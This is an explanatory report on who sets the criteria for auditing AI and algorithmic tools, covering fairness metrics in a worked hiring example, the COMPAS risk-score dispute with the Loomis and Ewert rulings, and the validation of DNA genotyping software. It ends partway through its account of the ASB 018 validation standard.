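# Who Sets the Criteria When AI Systems Are Audited in Medicine, Law, Policing, Lending and Hiring

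## What an audit criterion is and who can claim to set one

An AI audit is an assessment of an AI system by someone other than the team that built it. Hospitals, courts, police forces, lenders and employers use AI systems to help decide who gets a prescription, bail, a loan or a job interview. Audits are one of the main ways for outsiders to learn whether these systems work and whom they harm. The auditor checks the system against a criterion, which is a stated expectation, for example that a hiring tool should reject qualified women no more often than qualified men.

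The choice of criterion can decide an audit's result before testing starts, because the same system can do well by one sensible criterion and badly by another. Courts, professional boards, regulators, standards bodies, outside auditors and developers have all claimed the right to choose, sometimes in conflict with one another over the same system.

### What counts as an audit

People use the word "audit" loosely. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) surveyed 152 people in and around the field, 56 of whom had taken part in an audit, and described auditing as a practice with few widely adopted standards. One interviewee, Meredith Whittaker of the AI Now Institute, called AI auditing "sort of an aspirational category".

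*AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) defines an audit more strictly, as an independent assessment of an identified target against articulated expectations, with accountability as its purpose. The paper reviews 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022, along with the work of journalists, law firms, regulators, consultancies and campaign groups. "Independent" means that the assessors work separately from the engineers who built the system, though the same company may employ both. "Identified target" rules out studies of a hypothetical model that researchers trained only for their own paper. The expectations can be vague, but the auditor must have some. Accountability means that the findings should feed into a judgement with consequences for somebody, such as a recall, a redesign or a ban.

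Auditors vary in how independent they are of the company they audit. Costanza-Chock and colleagues distinguish first-party audits by a company's own staff, second-party audits by contractors, and third-party audits by people with no contract with the company. Whether auditors have a contract affects which criteria they use. Those under contract typically test for compliance with the company's own expectations or its industry's, according to Birhane and colleagues. Auditors without a contract choose their targets and tests based on the concerns of the people they represent, but they struggle to get the data.

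### Five decisions inside a criterion

An expectation can be as loose as a list of ethical principles. Before an auditor can test a system against it, someone has to decide five things: which quality matters, which number (the metric) measures it, which output the audit treats as correct (the reference answer), what value of the metric is acceptable (the pass mark), and what happens if the system fails. Different people can make these decisions. A legislature may choose the quality and a committee the metric, and the developer may end up deciding the rest because nobody else did.

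Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, reviewed 58 documents on audits that look beyond the AI model to the wider system around it. They counted 33 different qualities that an audit might assess, about seven per document. Technical performance appeared in 69 per cent of the documents. Lack of bias (45 per cent), fairness (31 per cent) and non-discrimination (26 per cent) were listed separately, though the boundaries between them are far from clear.

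*Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) shows why choosing a metric is a moral decision as well as a technical one. Its example is an app that claims to detect melanoma, a skin cancer, with "99.8% accuracy". Accuracy here is the share of all predictions that are right. Melanoma is so rare in the general population that a program that always answered "no melanoma" could score about as well. Accuracy also counts a missed cancer and a false alarm as equally bad. A developer could give missed cancers more weight, but someone would have to decide how much more, and choosing any number assumes that a patient's death can be traded against the efficiency of the health service. The choice of test data also matters, because a good overall score is weak evidence that the app works for black women if the test set contains few of them.

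For melanoma, human experts usually supply the reference answers by labelling the test images, so the app's score measures its agreement with those experts. If an expert mislabels an image, a correct answer from the app counts as an error. Other fields have nothing as firm as a medical label, so an auditor may have to rely on managers' ratings for a hiring tool, or on later arrests for a crime prediction tool.

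Lawmakers often don't set a pass mark. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate level of accuracy" but gives no figure. Birhane and colleagues found that AI audits don't often lead to a recall, a ban or a change in company policy.

### The same results under different criteria

In an invented example, an employer uses a tool to screen 1,000 applicants, 600 from group A and 400 from group B. The tool gives each applicant a score from 0 to 100, and the employer interviews everyone who scores at least 60, which is the threshold. The threshold determines which applicants get interviews, while the pass mark determines whether the tool passes the audit. The auditor asks experienced managers to read all the applications and say who is qualified, and uses their judgments as the reference answer.

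| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 600 | 400 |
| Qualified and selected | 240 | 120 |
| Qualified and rejected | 60 | 80 |
| Unqualified and selected | 60 | 60 |
| Unqualified and rejected | 240 | 140 |

The selection rate is the share of a group that the tool selects. It selects 300 of 600 people in group A, or 50 per cent, and 180 of 400 in group B, or 45 per cent. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group, so group B's is 45/50, or 0.90.

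The false positive rate is the share of truly negative cases that the system marks as positive. Here it is the share of unqualified people who get an interview, which is 60 of 300 in group A (20 per cent) and 60 of 200 in group B (30 per cent). The false negative rate is the share of truly positive cases that the system marks as negative. Here it is the share of qualified people who get no interview, which is 60 of 300 in group A (20 per cent) and 80 of 200 in group B (40 per cent).

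Suppose two auditors assess the tool and both calculate correctly. One applies the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from US employment law that treats an impact ratio below 0.80 as a sign of discrimination, and the tool passes comfortably. The other requires the two groups' false negative rates to be within 5 percentage points of each other. The tool fails this test by a wide margin, because a qualified person from group B is twice as likely to miss out as one from group A.

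Suppose the second auditor distrusts the managers and gives every applicant a skills test instead. Group A's figures happen to stay the same. In group B, 150 people count as qualified under the test, compared with 200 under the managers' judgments. The tool had selected 120 of those 150 and rejected 30, so the false negative rate in group B drops to 20 per cent. The tool now meets the criterion it failed before, although its decision on every applicant is the same.

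The pass mark can also change the verdict. With a minimum impact ratio of 0.95, the tool fails the first auditor's test too. The threshold changes the results themselves. If the employer interviews everyone who scores 50 or more, the tool will normally turn away fewer qualified people and let through more unqualified ones, so an auditor who tested at 60 has learned rather little about the tool as the employer runs it. The numbers also don't determine what should happen next. The employer might have to drop the tool, or only post the impact ratio on its website.

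An imperfect tool usually cannot meet every fairness measure at once when the groups differ in their share of truly positive cases, as the dispute over criminal risk scores showed.

### Accountability and the claimants

In political science, Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The possibility of consequences distinguishes accountability from merely providing information. A company that publishes its test results is transparent, but Bovens would not call it accountable if no particular body can question it and it cannot face consequences. The body that judges need not be the one that imposes the consequences. Many national audit offices, for example, can expose waste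 but have to leave the remedy to parliament.

Public organisations answer to several forums at once, and these generally apply different criteria of responsible conduct. Bovens calls this "the problem of many eyes". AI developers and the deployers that use their systems on people are in much the same position, and the bodies that would like to judge them draw their authority from different sources.

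Courts can claim to set criteria because the law empowers them to compel parties to appear and to issue binding rulings. Bovens considers legal accountability the least ambiguous kind, because judges work from detailed standards in statutes and precedents. But statutes against discrimination seldom name a metric, and courts rule only on disputes brought to them.

Professional boards rely on expertise, backed by the power to license. They write codes that bind their members and enforce those codes through peer review. After a medical error, for example, a disciplinary tribunal examines whether the individual physician met the profession's standards. This arrangement assumes a licensed human, so a board that wants to judge software must first argue that the software is doing the profession's work.

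The sociologist Andrew Abbott developed a theory of such claims. In *Jurisdictional Conflicts* (1986), he argued that professions compete for control of work, and found that American lawyers had competed mainly with corporations and English lawyers mainly with the state. His 1988 book, reviewed in *The system of professions*, argues that professions expand into new areas of work by using abstract knowledge to define a problem as their own, and that the contest may end in a takeover or a negotiated division of the work.

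Regulators act under statute. Four British regulators, covering competition, financial services, data protection and communications, cooperate in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). Its *Auditing algorithms* (2022) lists their legal powers, such as the competition authority's power to demand a firm's data and code. It also warns that an audit without commonly agreed standards can offer advice but no assurance, and raises the question of who should develop those standards but does not answer it. New York City's consumer and worker protection department, DCWP (2023), answered it for hiring tools with a rule that requires auditors to calculate selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity.

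Standards bodies are usually private organisations whose committees write technical rules. Their claim to set criteria rests on a procedure in which interested parties can take part and a text goes forward once the committee broadly accepts it. Legislators can add to this authority. Under the EU AI Act, a developer that follows an officially adopted European standard is legally presumed to have met the matching requirement, although Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that using the standard is voluntary.

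Outside auditors base their claim to set criteria on their methods and their independence. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write about the companies behind the most capable general-purpose models. They argue that auditors should be able to define metrics and criteria themselves, since otherwise they only validate an approach the company has already chosen. They also want auditors to be free of commercial and political influence, which is difficult when the audited company pays them. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) is less hopeful that auditors can be fully separate from the companies they audit. It describes independence, benchmarks and methods as things that auditors, standards bodies and firms increasingly negotiate among themselves.

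Developers know the system best and control it. The DRCF regulators say that developers know more than deployers, who in turn know more than regulators or consumers. This gives developers influence over criteria even when they claim no right to it, because they decide what to measure and what to release. Developers had a role in 47 per cent of the documents that Davis and colleagues reviewed, and domain experts in 45 per cent. To establish how serious a risk was, audits typically relied on one of these two groups to set suitable pass marks.

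The people whom a system screens, scores or treats have a different claim, because they bear its errors. Costanza-Chock and colleagues recommend that audits directly involve those most likely to suffer harm. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) proposes prioritising groups by their exposure to failures, knowledge of the field, authority to decide and relevance to the risks of deployment. A group can rank high on one of these grounds and low on another, as when a rejected job applicant is highly exposed to failures but has no authority, which is usually the case. End-users had a role in 40 per cent of the documents in Davis and colleagues' review, but the user of a medical or welfare tool is often the doctor or social worker rather than the patient or family.

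Consulting affected people does not by itself make anyone accountable to them. Bovens distinguishes participation, which feeds into a decision beforehand, from accountability, which comes afterwards and includes judgement and possible consequences.

### Legitimacy

A body may have the power to set a criterion even when the people affected have little reason to accept its choice. Legitimacy gives them a reason. Scharpf (1998), in *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation*, asks what could create a moral duty to obey a collective decision that goes against one's own preferences, and takes two answers from Abraham Lincoln's Gettysburg Address. The first is government "by the people", in which decisions come from the preferences of those who must live under them. Scharpf calls this the input side. The output side is government "for the people", which creates the duty by serving the common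 interest and includes safeguards against a majority abusing a minority.

An input argument for the criterion used to audit the invented hiring tool would be that applicants had a say in it, perhaps through an elected city council. An output argument would be that the criterion catches the tools that do damage. Scharpf also worries about decisions that affect people outside the community that made them, as when a central bank's interest rate causes job losses in a neighbouring country. A technical committee raises a similar worry when its rules govern how people who have never heard of it are treated.

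The political scientist Vivien Schmidt added fair procedure as a third source of legitimacy, which she called "throughput". She introduced it in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (2010) and developed it in *Is there a deficit of throughput legitimacy in the EU?* (2019). It concerns whether the process between input and output is competent, accountable, transparent, inclusive and open to consultation. In Schmidt's account, good results and wide participation may each make up for a lack of the other, but good procedure cannot make up for a lack of either. Bad procedure can undermine both. Her example is the European Commission under Jacques Santer, which resigned in 1999 over charges of nepotism and abusive contracting that overshadowed its real achievements. If the same holds for audits, a standards committee with impeccable rules would still need to show that its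 criterion works or that the people affected had a part in setting it.

Scharpf and Schmidt were writing about governments and the European Union, so their work should be applied cautiously to private auditors, whose criteria bind nobody on their own. A private auditor's criterion comes closer to being binding when a regulator adopts it or a deployer refuses to buy systems that don't meet it. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, applies the idea of legitimacy directly to AI. He uses it in a more sociological sense, in which power is legitimate when people recognise it as rule-bound, justified and exercised by institutions that speak for them. One of his concerns is that private companies exercise authority over the public without authorisation the public would recognise. On this view, patients could have grounds to object to a developer's criterion for a medical AI even if the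 system performed well by it.

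## Criminal risk scores: two definitions of bias and a court that chose neither

In 2016, the conflict between fairness measures in the invented hiring example arose publicly over a real program, COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), which estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Journalists tested it on records from a Florida county and concluded that it was biased against black defendants. Its developer, Northpointe, analysed the same data and rejected that conclusion. Seven weeks after the journalists published, Wisconsin's highest court ruled on whether judges could use COMPAS when sentencing.

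### What COMPAS predicts and how judges use it

COMPAS uses information from a defendant's criminal file and an interview. As the Supreme Court of Wisconsin explained in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), it scores three risks from 1 to 10: reoffending before trial, reoffending in general, and violent reoffending. Northpointe treats the formula as a trade secret. Its guide for practitioners indicates that the scores depend mostly on criminal history and, to a limited extent, on factors such as drug use and criminal associates.

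A risk score describes a group of similar people, as a car insurer's premium does. The Wisconsin corrections department warns its staff that a young, unemployed offender who was first arrested early in life and has failed on supervision will score medium or high for violence, even with no violent offence on record.

Northpointe designed COMPAS to help corrections staff plan supervision and treatment, but courts later began to use it for other decisions. Officials in Broward County, Florida, use it mainly to decide whom to release before trial. Wisconsin adopted it as its statewide corrections tool in 2012, and judges there received the scores as an attachment to the report they read before sentencing.

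### ProPublica's test

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, from May 2016, describes the method behind the journalists' finding. The news organisation used Florida's open-records law to get the scores of everyone Broward County assessed in 2013 and 2014. It kept only the people scored before trial, matched them to court records by name and date of birth, and checked who had been arrested for a new offence within two years. Traffic tickets and arrests for missing a hearing did not count.

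COMPAS labels scores of 1 to 4 "low", 5 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 10 "high". ProPublica treated both medium and high scores as predictions of reoffending, because Northpointe's guide indicates that they attract more interest from supervision agencies than low scores do. ProPublica had two full years of records for 7,214 people, of whom 6,150 were black or white.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
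|---|---|---|
| Not rearrested, scored low | 990 | 1,139 |
| Not rearrested, scored medium or high | 805 | 349 |
| Rearrested, scored low | 532 | 461 |
| Rearrested, scored medium or high | 1,369 | 505 |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Share of those scored medium or high who were rearrested | 63% | 59% |

Among people who were not rearrested, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a medium or high score. Among people who were rearrested, white defendants were much more likely to have a low score. Raising the threshold to count only "high" scores didn't remove the gap. ProPublica found that black defendants were then three times as likely as white defendants to be wrongly rated high risk.

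ProPublica also measured how well COMPAS ranks people. In pairs where only one defendant reoffended, that defendant had the higher score about 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The rate was almost the same for both races. Northpointe's earlier study had found 68 per cent. Both figures are below the 70 per cent that Northpointe, following a rule of thumb in the research literature, described as typically satisfactory.

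*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) shows that ProPublica's dataset contained too many reoffenders, which put the two-year reoffending rate at 45.1 per cent instead of 36.2 per cent. Correcting the mistake changes the figures in the table's last row but has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

### Northpointe's reply

In *Response to ProPublica*, published under its later brand name, equivant, Northpointe rejected the finding of racial bias outright. It preferred the measure in the last row of the table, positive predictive value (PPV), which is the share of people labelled risky who go on to reoffend. A tool has predictive parity if its PPV is the same for each group, and Northpointe argued that COMPAS had it.

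Other critics of ProPublica used a closely related test, calibration, which requires each score, such as a 7, to correspond to the same likelihood of reoffending for both races. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, checked both claims against ProPublica's data. COMPAS was approximately calibrated. At the threshold ProPublica used and at every higher one, it had predictive parity but unequal error rates.

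Northpointe calculated what share of the defendants labeled risky went on to reoffend, which is what a judge looking at a score wants to know. ProPublica calculated what share of the defendants who did not reoffend had been labeled risky. A defendant who does not intend to commit another crime has good reason to care more about ProPublica's measure.

### Why both can be right

Chouldechova showed that the two measures are mathematically related. Let p be the share of a group that reoffends, FNR the false negative rate and FPR the false positive rate.

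The tool correctly flags a share p × (1−FNR) of the group. For every correct flag there are (1−PPV)/PPV wrong ones: if 60 per cent of flags are correct, each correct flag comes with 0.4/0.6, or two-thirds, of a wrong one. Multiplying the two gives the wrong flags as a share of the whole group. The false positive rate counts them as a share of non-reoffenders only, so the last step is to divide by 1−p:

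FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR)

A tool can have the same PPV (0.6) and false negative rate (0.4) in two groups of 1,000 people and still have different false positive rates. If half of the first group reoffend, the tool catches 300 of those 500 people. Since 60 per cent of its flags are correct, it flags 500 people in all, including 200 of the 500 who do not reoffend, a false positive rate of 40 per cent. If 30 per cent of the second group reoffend, the tool catches 180 of those 300 people and flags 300 in all, including 120 of the 700 who do not reoffend, a false positive rate of about 17 per cent. Flagged people are equally likely to reoffend in both groups, but people who do not reoffend are more than twice as likely to be flagged in the first group.

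In the Broward data, 51 per cent of black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants were rearrested. Because these rates differed, any tool with predictive parity had to have unequal error rates of some kind. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, among others, reached a similar result at about the same time. They proved that a calibrated tool generally cannot give non-reoffenders in both groups the same average score and also do so for reoffenders. The conflict disappears if the groups reoffend at the same rate or the tool makes no mistakes, neither of which is likely in criminal justice.

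### What the theorem leaves to judgement

The identity rules out some combinations but gives no reason to prefer one of the rest. Chouldechova, who calls fairness a social and ethical concept rather than a statistical one, sets out three options. A developer can keep predictive parity and equalise only the false positive rates, keep it and equalise only the false negative rates, or give it up and equalise both.

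To bring the black false positive rate down to the white one while keeping predictive parity, COMPAS would have to miss about 70 per cent of black reoffenders, up from 28 per cent. Chouldechova thinks that giving up predictive parity may be better in at least some cases. One way is to set a different threshold for each race, but then defendants with the same score could be treated differently because of their race, which many people would also call discrimination.

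The right choice depends partly on what happens to people with high scores. Suppose a court gives every defendant above the threshold a year in jail and everyone else none. Average sentences for black and white non-reoffenders would then differ by the gap in false positive rates multiplied by a year, or about two and a half months on ProPublica's figures. If a high score led to drug treatment or help with housing instead, the same gap might benefit black defendants. The choice also depends on how harmful each kind of error is. Chouldechova cites estimates that failing to flag a reoffender is between 2.6 and 15 or more times as harmful as flagging someone who would not reoffend, though these ratios are as much value judgements as measurements.

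ProPublica and Northpointe agreed on the reference answer. Northpointe had defined reoffending in an earlier study as an arrest that led to a charge, and ProPublica adapted that definition. But an arrest is imperfect evidence of a crime, because police may arrest an innocent person and never identify many offenders. FBI figures for 2015, which Chouldechova quotes, show that police cleared 46 per cent of violent crimes and 19.4 per cent of property crimes. Some of the people counted as non-reoffenders had probably committed crimes without being caught.

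Using arrests to measure reoffending would matter less if police caught the same share of offenders in every group. If they catch a larger share of black offenders than of white offenders, the true gap in reoffending is smaller than the gap in arrests, and COMPAS was right about some of the white defendants it seemed to have flagged wrongly. Both sides' figures would then be wrong. More arrest data would not fix this, because it would come from the same police.

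### State v. Loomis

Wisconsin prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high risk on all three scales. The report containing the scores included a warning that they were not meant to determine whether an offender goes to prison or for how long. The trial judge nevertheless told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as a high risk to the community, and listed the risk assessment, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history among his reasons for ruling out probation. He sentenced Loomis to six years of confinement and five of supervision.

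Loomis argued on appeal that the use of COMPAS had denied him due process because the secret formula kept him from checking the score's accuracy, the score described a group rather than him, and it took his sex into account. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin rejected all three arguments in July 2016. On secrecy, it held that he could check the 21 questions and answers about his record that fed into the score and argue that the result was wrong. This safeguard is limited, since correct answers don't show whether the formula weighs them sensibly. On group data, it held that a score was acceptable as one factor among several.

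The court did take a position on the fairness of using sex, holding that it served accuracy rather than discrimination. Men reoffend more often than women on average, so a tool that ignored sex would misjudge both. The parties could not agree on how COMPAS used sex, because the formula was secret. In Broward County, ProPublica found that 61 per cent of men rated high risk reoffended, compared with 48 per cent of women with the same rating, so the rating there overstated women's risk relative to men's.

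The court allowed judges to consider COMPAS when diverting low-risk offenders from prison, assessing whether someone can be supervised safely in the community, and setting the terms of supervision. They may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it may not be the deciding factor on supervision. The permitted and forbidden uses are hard to separate in practice, because if a low score can keep one offender out of prison, a high score can be the reason a similar offender is imprisoned.

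Any report that includes COMPAS scores must also carry written warnings that:

- the developer has invoked trade secrecy to withhold how the program weighs factors and calculates scores;
- the scores can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk individual;
- some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk;
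- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has completed a validation study for Wisconsin's population, and such tools need constant monitoring and updating;
- Northpointe developed COMPAS for corrections departments, not for sentencing.

The judges cited ProPublica's error rates by race, noted that Northpointe disputed them, and listed favourable and unfavourable studies from New York and California. They said they could not evaluate the research and declined to endorse any of it. They did not say whether equal error rates or predictive parity was the right test, how accurate a tool must be, or how large a racial gap would be too large. They also did not order Wisconsin to carry out the missing validation study. The ruling was this limited partly because Loomis had not claimed a violation of equal protection, the constitutional guarantee against discrimination, and because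 the rules on admitting scientific evidence don't apply at sentencing.

A majority of the court also refused, without giving a reason, to let Northpointe file a brief on the history and accuracy of COMPAS. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the outcome of the case, called the refusal a mistake. At the hearing, the judges had repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS worked and got few answers, and she wrote that the court "needed all the help it could get." She would also have required sentencing judges to assess the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record, which would have given each judge part of an auditor's role.

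Instead, each judge reads the warnings and decides how much weight to give the score. Others cannot easily check that decision. Loomis's trial judge had not seen the new warnings, but he said afterwards that he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS. The Supreme Court accepted this and upheld the sentence. The company announced the ruling under the headline "Court Affirms the Use of COMPAS in Sentencing".

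### Ewert v. Canada

Two years later Canada's highest court faced a similar gap in the evidence and made the government responsible for filling it. Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving two life sentences for murder and attempted murder, objected to five tools that the Correctional Service of Canada, which runs the federal prisons, used to assess psychopathy and the risk of reoffending. The tools were psychological checklists and statistical scales, much simpler than most of what people now call AI. Researchers had developed and tested them mainly on non-Indigenous people. The results influenced decisions about Ewert's security level, parole and temporary absences.

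As the Supreme Court of Canada recounted in *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), Ewert first complained in April 2000. The service acknowledged that it knew of no research validating the tools for Indigenous offenders and said it would get an outside opinion, but never did. In 2005 it closed his complaint on the grounds that a review was under way. Ten years later, the trial judge found no evidence that anyone had finished the review.

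Ewert's expert witness, the psychologist Stephen Hart, testified that the tools were probably less reliable for Indigenous people to some degree, but he could not say whether the difference was tolerable or profound. The Federal Court of Appeal ruled against Ewert because he had not proved that the tools gave false results. The Supreme Court disagreed by seven votes to two. Canadian law requires the prison service to take "all reasonable steps" to ensure that its information about offenders is as accurate as possible. Ewert therefore only had to show that the service had not taken such steps, and it had ignored credible doubts about the tools for nearly two decades.

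The government had argued that the duty covered only record-keeping, and that "accuracy" was the wrong word for statistical scores, which vary in how strongly they predict. The majority replied that, in that case, the service should make sure it relies on scores that predict strongly. The majority also relied on a provision that requires the service to respect cultural differences and respond to the needs of Indigenous people. In its view, treating every offender identically was not enough to treat them all fairly. Two judges dissented because they read the duty as a duty to keep accurate records and thought Ewert should have challenged the individual decisions made about him.

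To keep using the tools, the service would at least have to research whether, and by how much, they worked differently for Indigenous offenders. Depending on the results, it might have to modify the tools or stop using them. This goes well beyond Wisconsin's warnings because it requires the deployer to produce evidence. But the court did not define an acceptable difference, choose a metric or require the research to be independent. It also rejected Ewert's constitutional claims because nobody had shown that the tools overestimated Indigenous offenders' risk. He won a declaration that the service had broken the law, but it did not overturn any decision about him.

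### After Ewert

The Canadian Association of Elizabeth Fry Societies, which works with criminalised women and had intervened in the case, was unhappy that the court had left the research to the prison service. Nelligan Law's *Discrimination in Canada’s Prisons* quotes the association's view that the service had a long record of failing to do such research. Indigenous Watchdog, a site that follows Canadian policy on Indigenous peoples, reproduces a recommendation that the service explain publicly in 2019–2020 how it would respond to the ruling, and have external, independent experts test every risk tool it used on Indigenous offenders.

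Some research did follow from within government. Public Safety Canada's *Evaluation of Risk Assessment Tools for Indigenous Individuals* summarises a study of 653 Indigenous and 1,560 white men convicted of sexual crimes. It examined Static-99R, a revised version of one of the five disputed tools, and the related Static-2002R. The researchers tested how often each tool ranked a reoffender above a non-reoffender, and whether its predicted reoffending rates matched the actual ones. Static-99R ranked these pairs correctly 66 per cent of the time for Indigenous men and 72 per cent for white men, and its predicted rates for Indigenous men were close to the actual ones. The researchers found no evidence that it was culturally biased and supported its use. Static-2002R ranked pairs correctly 61 per cent of the time for Indigenous men and overestimated their risk. The researchers advised against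 using it, though that comparison included only 101 Indigenous men.

This evidence is useful, and the researchers were willing to reject a tool, but they also chose the criterion. They described 66 per cent as good, although it falls short of the 70 per cent rule of thumb that Northpointe had quoted. Their second test, the match between predicted and actual rates, is similar to Northpointe's definition of fairness. Within five years, 16.2 per cent of the Indigenous men and 11.9 per cent of the white men had committed another sexual offence. By Chouldechova's reasoning, a tool that passes such a test may well flag a larger share of harmless Indigenous men than of harmless white men. The published summary gives no false positive rates. One of the three researchers, R. Karl Hanson, had also helped to create the original Static-99. The study covered only men convicted of sexual crimes.

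The dispute has since moved to the Custody Rating Scale, a 12-question form that the prison service developed in the 1980s to help set security levels. According to Indigenous Watchdog's summary, a Globe and Mail investigation found that this scale and other important tools were biased against racialised and female inmates and led to harsher security ratings. In *Kahnapace v. Canada (Attorney General)* (2023), the Federal Court refused to certify a class action that two women sought to bring for all Indigenous women held in federal custody since 1991.

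The Federal Court of Appeal upheld that refusal on 11 March 2025, in a case now called *Michel v. Canada*. But according to Law360's *Federal Court of Appeal decision keeps class action alive involving Indigenous women*, it allowed the lead plaintiff, Aileen Michel, to rewrite her claim of systemic discrimination and apply again, using the evidence already before the Federal Court. Canadian Lawyer reports that she argues a biased tool discriminates against the group as a whole, whatever happened to any individual woman. If the courts accept this argument, an audit showing unequal results across a prison population could support a constitutional claim without each woman having to prove that the scale had put her at the wrong security level.

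## DNA analysis software: forensic laboratories, their standard and the courts

Arrest records cannot show for certain who reoffended, so both sides in the COMPAS dispute relied on a doubtful reference answer. Forensic laboratories that test DNA software have a much better reference answer, because they can mix DNA from volunteers and know exactly whose DNA each sample contains. They also largely agree on what to measure. The open question is how often the software may be wrong, and with what kinds of sample, before a laboratory has to stop using it. A standards body, the laboratories themselves, a panel of presidential science advisers and many judges have all had a chance to answer this question, but only the advisers gave a general answer in numbers.

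Probabilistic genotyping software interprets DNA samples that are too mixed or too faint for an analyst to read by eye. It relies more on statistical modelling and simulation than on the machine learning behind most recent AI. The two leading programs in the United States are STRmix, which a New Zealand government institute helped to create, and TrueAllele, from the Pittsburgh company Cybergenetics. According to its developers' figures from March 2025, 91 US laboratories used STRmix, and it had featured in more than 690,000 cases worldwide (quoted in Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026, *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*).

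### From a mixed sample to a likelihood ratio

Forensic DNA tests examine about twenty places on the genome where a short sequence repeats. The number of repeats varies between people. Everyone has two versions, or alleles, at each place, one from each parent. The laboratory names each allele by its number of repeats, such as 12 or 14. A machine plots a peak for each allele it detects, and a taller peak means more DNA.

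A clean sample from one person shows one or two peaks at each place. A swab from a gun that four people have handled might show seven, some of them shared by two people. The laboratory's copying process also adds small false peaks beside the real ones, and scarce or degraded DNA may produce no peak at all.

The analyst decides how many people contributed to the sample and enters that number into the program. The program then tries out combinations of genotypes (pairs of alleles) for those people, along with different amounts of DNA from each. It calculates how well each combination explains the peaks and repeats this many thousands of times. Each combination ends up with a weight, and the program compares the weighted combinations with the suspect's profile. The output is a likelihood ratio (LR):

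LR = probability of the peaks if the suspect contributed ÷ probability of the peaks if an unknown person contributed instead

Suppose a stain contains DNA from a victim, whose profile the laboratory has, and one other person. At one place on the genome, three possible genotypes for the other person could explain the peaks that the victim's DNA does not.

| Genotype of the other person | Weight | Share of the population | Weight × share |
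|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 14 | 0.80 | 4% | 0.032 |
| 14, 14 | 0.15 | 2% | 0.003 |
| 14, 15 | 0.05 | 10% | 0.005 |
| Total | | | 0.040 |

The suspect's genotype is 12, 14, so the top of the ratio is 0.80. A random stranger could have any genotype, so the bottom is the average over the population, 0.040. The LR is 0.80/0.040, or 20. Laboratories choose places that people inherit roughly independently, so the program can multiply the results. Five places with an LR of 20 each give a combined LR of 3.2 million.

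An LR of 10,000 means that the peaks are 10,000 times as probable if the suspect contributed as if a stranger did. The odds that he contributed also depend on the other evidence, so it is a mistake, though an easy one, to read the LR as odds of 10,000 to 1. If the other evidence leaves a million other people equally likely to be the source, his odds start at 1 to 1,000,000 and the DNA raises them to 1 to 100. If the other evidence already puts the odds at 1 to 10, the same LR raises them to 1,000 to 1. An LR below 1 lowers the odds that he contributed.

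The result also depends on how many contributors the analyst enters. A person adds at most two alleles at each place tested, so seven different alleles mean at least four people. But five people who share some alleles may also show only seven. If the analyst then enters four, the program has to fit five people's DNA into four profiles and may exclude someone whose DNA is in the sample. When New York City's medical examiner tested STRmix in 2021, analysts underestimated the number of contributors in 25 of 40 five-person mixtures, and several of the program's false negatives came from such samples. Experts can also reach different counts for the same sample. In *United States v. Williams* (2019), a double murder case, a laboratory found at least five contributors on a car door handle in 2012 and four when it retested the sample in 2018, according to Midpage's summary.

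The LR also depends on the alternative chosen. A high LR that compares the suspect with an unrelated stranger is much weaker evidence if the suspect's brother might have touched the gun, because brothers share many alleles.

### The developer's validation and the laboratory's own

Validation has two parts. In developmental validation, the developer or another laboratory shows that the program's mathematics and settings work as intended. In internal validation, each laboratory tests the program with its own equipment and procedures before using it on real cases. Internal validation is supposed to set the operational range, meaning the kinds of sample for which the laboratory has shown acceptable performance. The most important characteristics of a sample are the number of contributors, the proportions in which their DNA is mixed and the total amount of DNA.

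Jin and colleagues treat internal validation as an audit. The label fits because the laboratory did not build the software, but a laboratory that plans to use a program has a stake in the result. The developer may also do part of the work. According to a memo at the front of the Colorado Bureau of Investigation's validation report, ESR, the New Zealand institute behind STRmix, submitted the summary and data files to the laboratory.

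### A standard that asks laboratories to "address" accuracy

In 2009 the National Academy of Sciences criticised much of American forensic science and called for standards. The American Academy of Forensic Sciences responded in 2015 by setting up a standards board, whose procedures have to meet national requirements for openness, balance and consensus. The AAFS Standards Board's *Standard for Validation of Probabilistic Genotyping Systems* (2020), or ASB 018, requires internal validation studies to "address" four things:

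- accuracy, which is whether the program gives the same LR as a calculation by hand or by other software in simple cases;
- sensitivity, which is whether it supports the presence of people who did contribute;
- specificity, which is whether it supports the absence of people who did not;
- precision, which is how much the LR varies when the program runs again on the same data.

The standard specifies the metrics but sets no pass mark or minimum number of samples. The reference answers come from the laboratory's own mixtures, and its own DNA technical leader approves the documents that demonstrate conformance.

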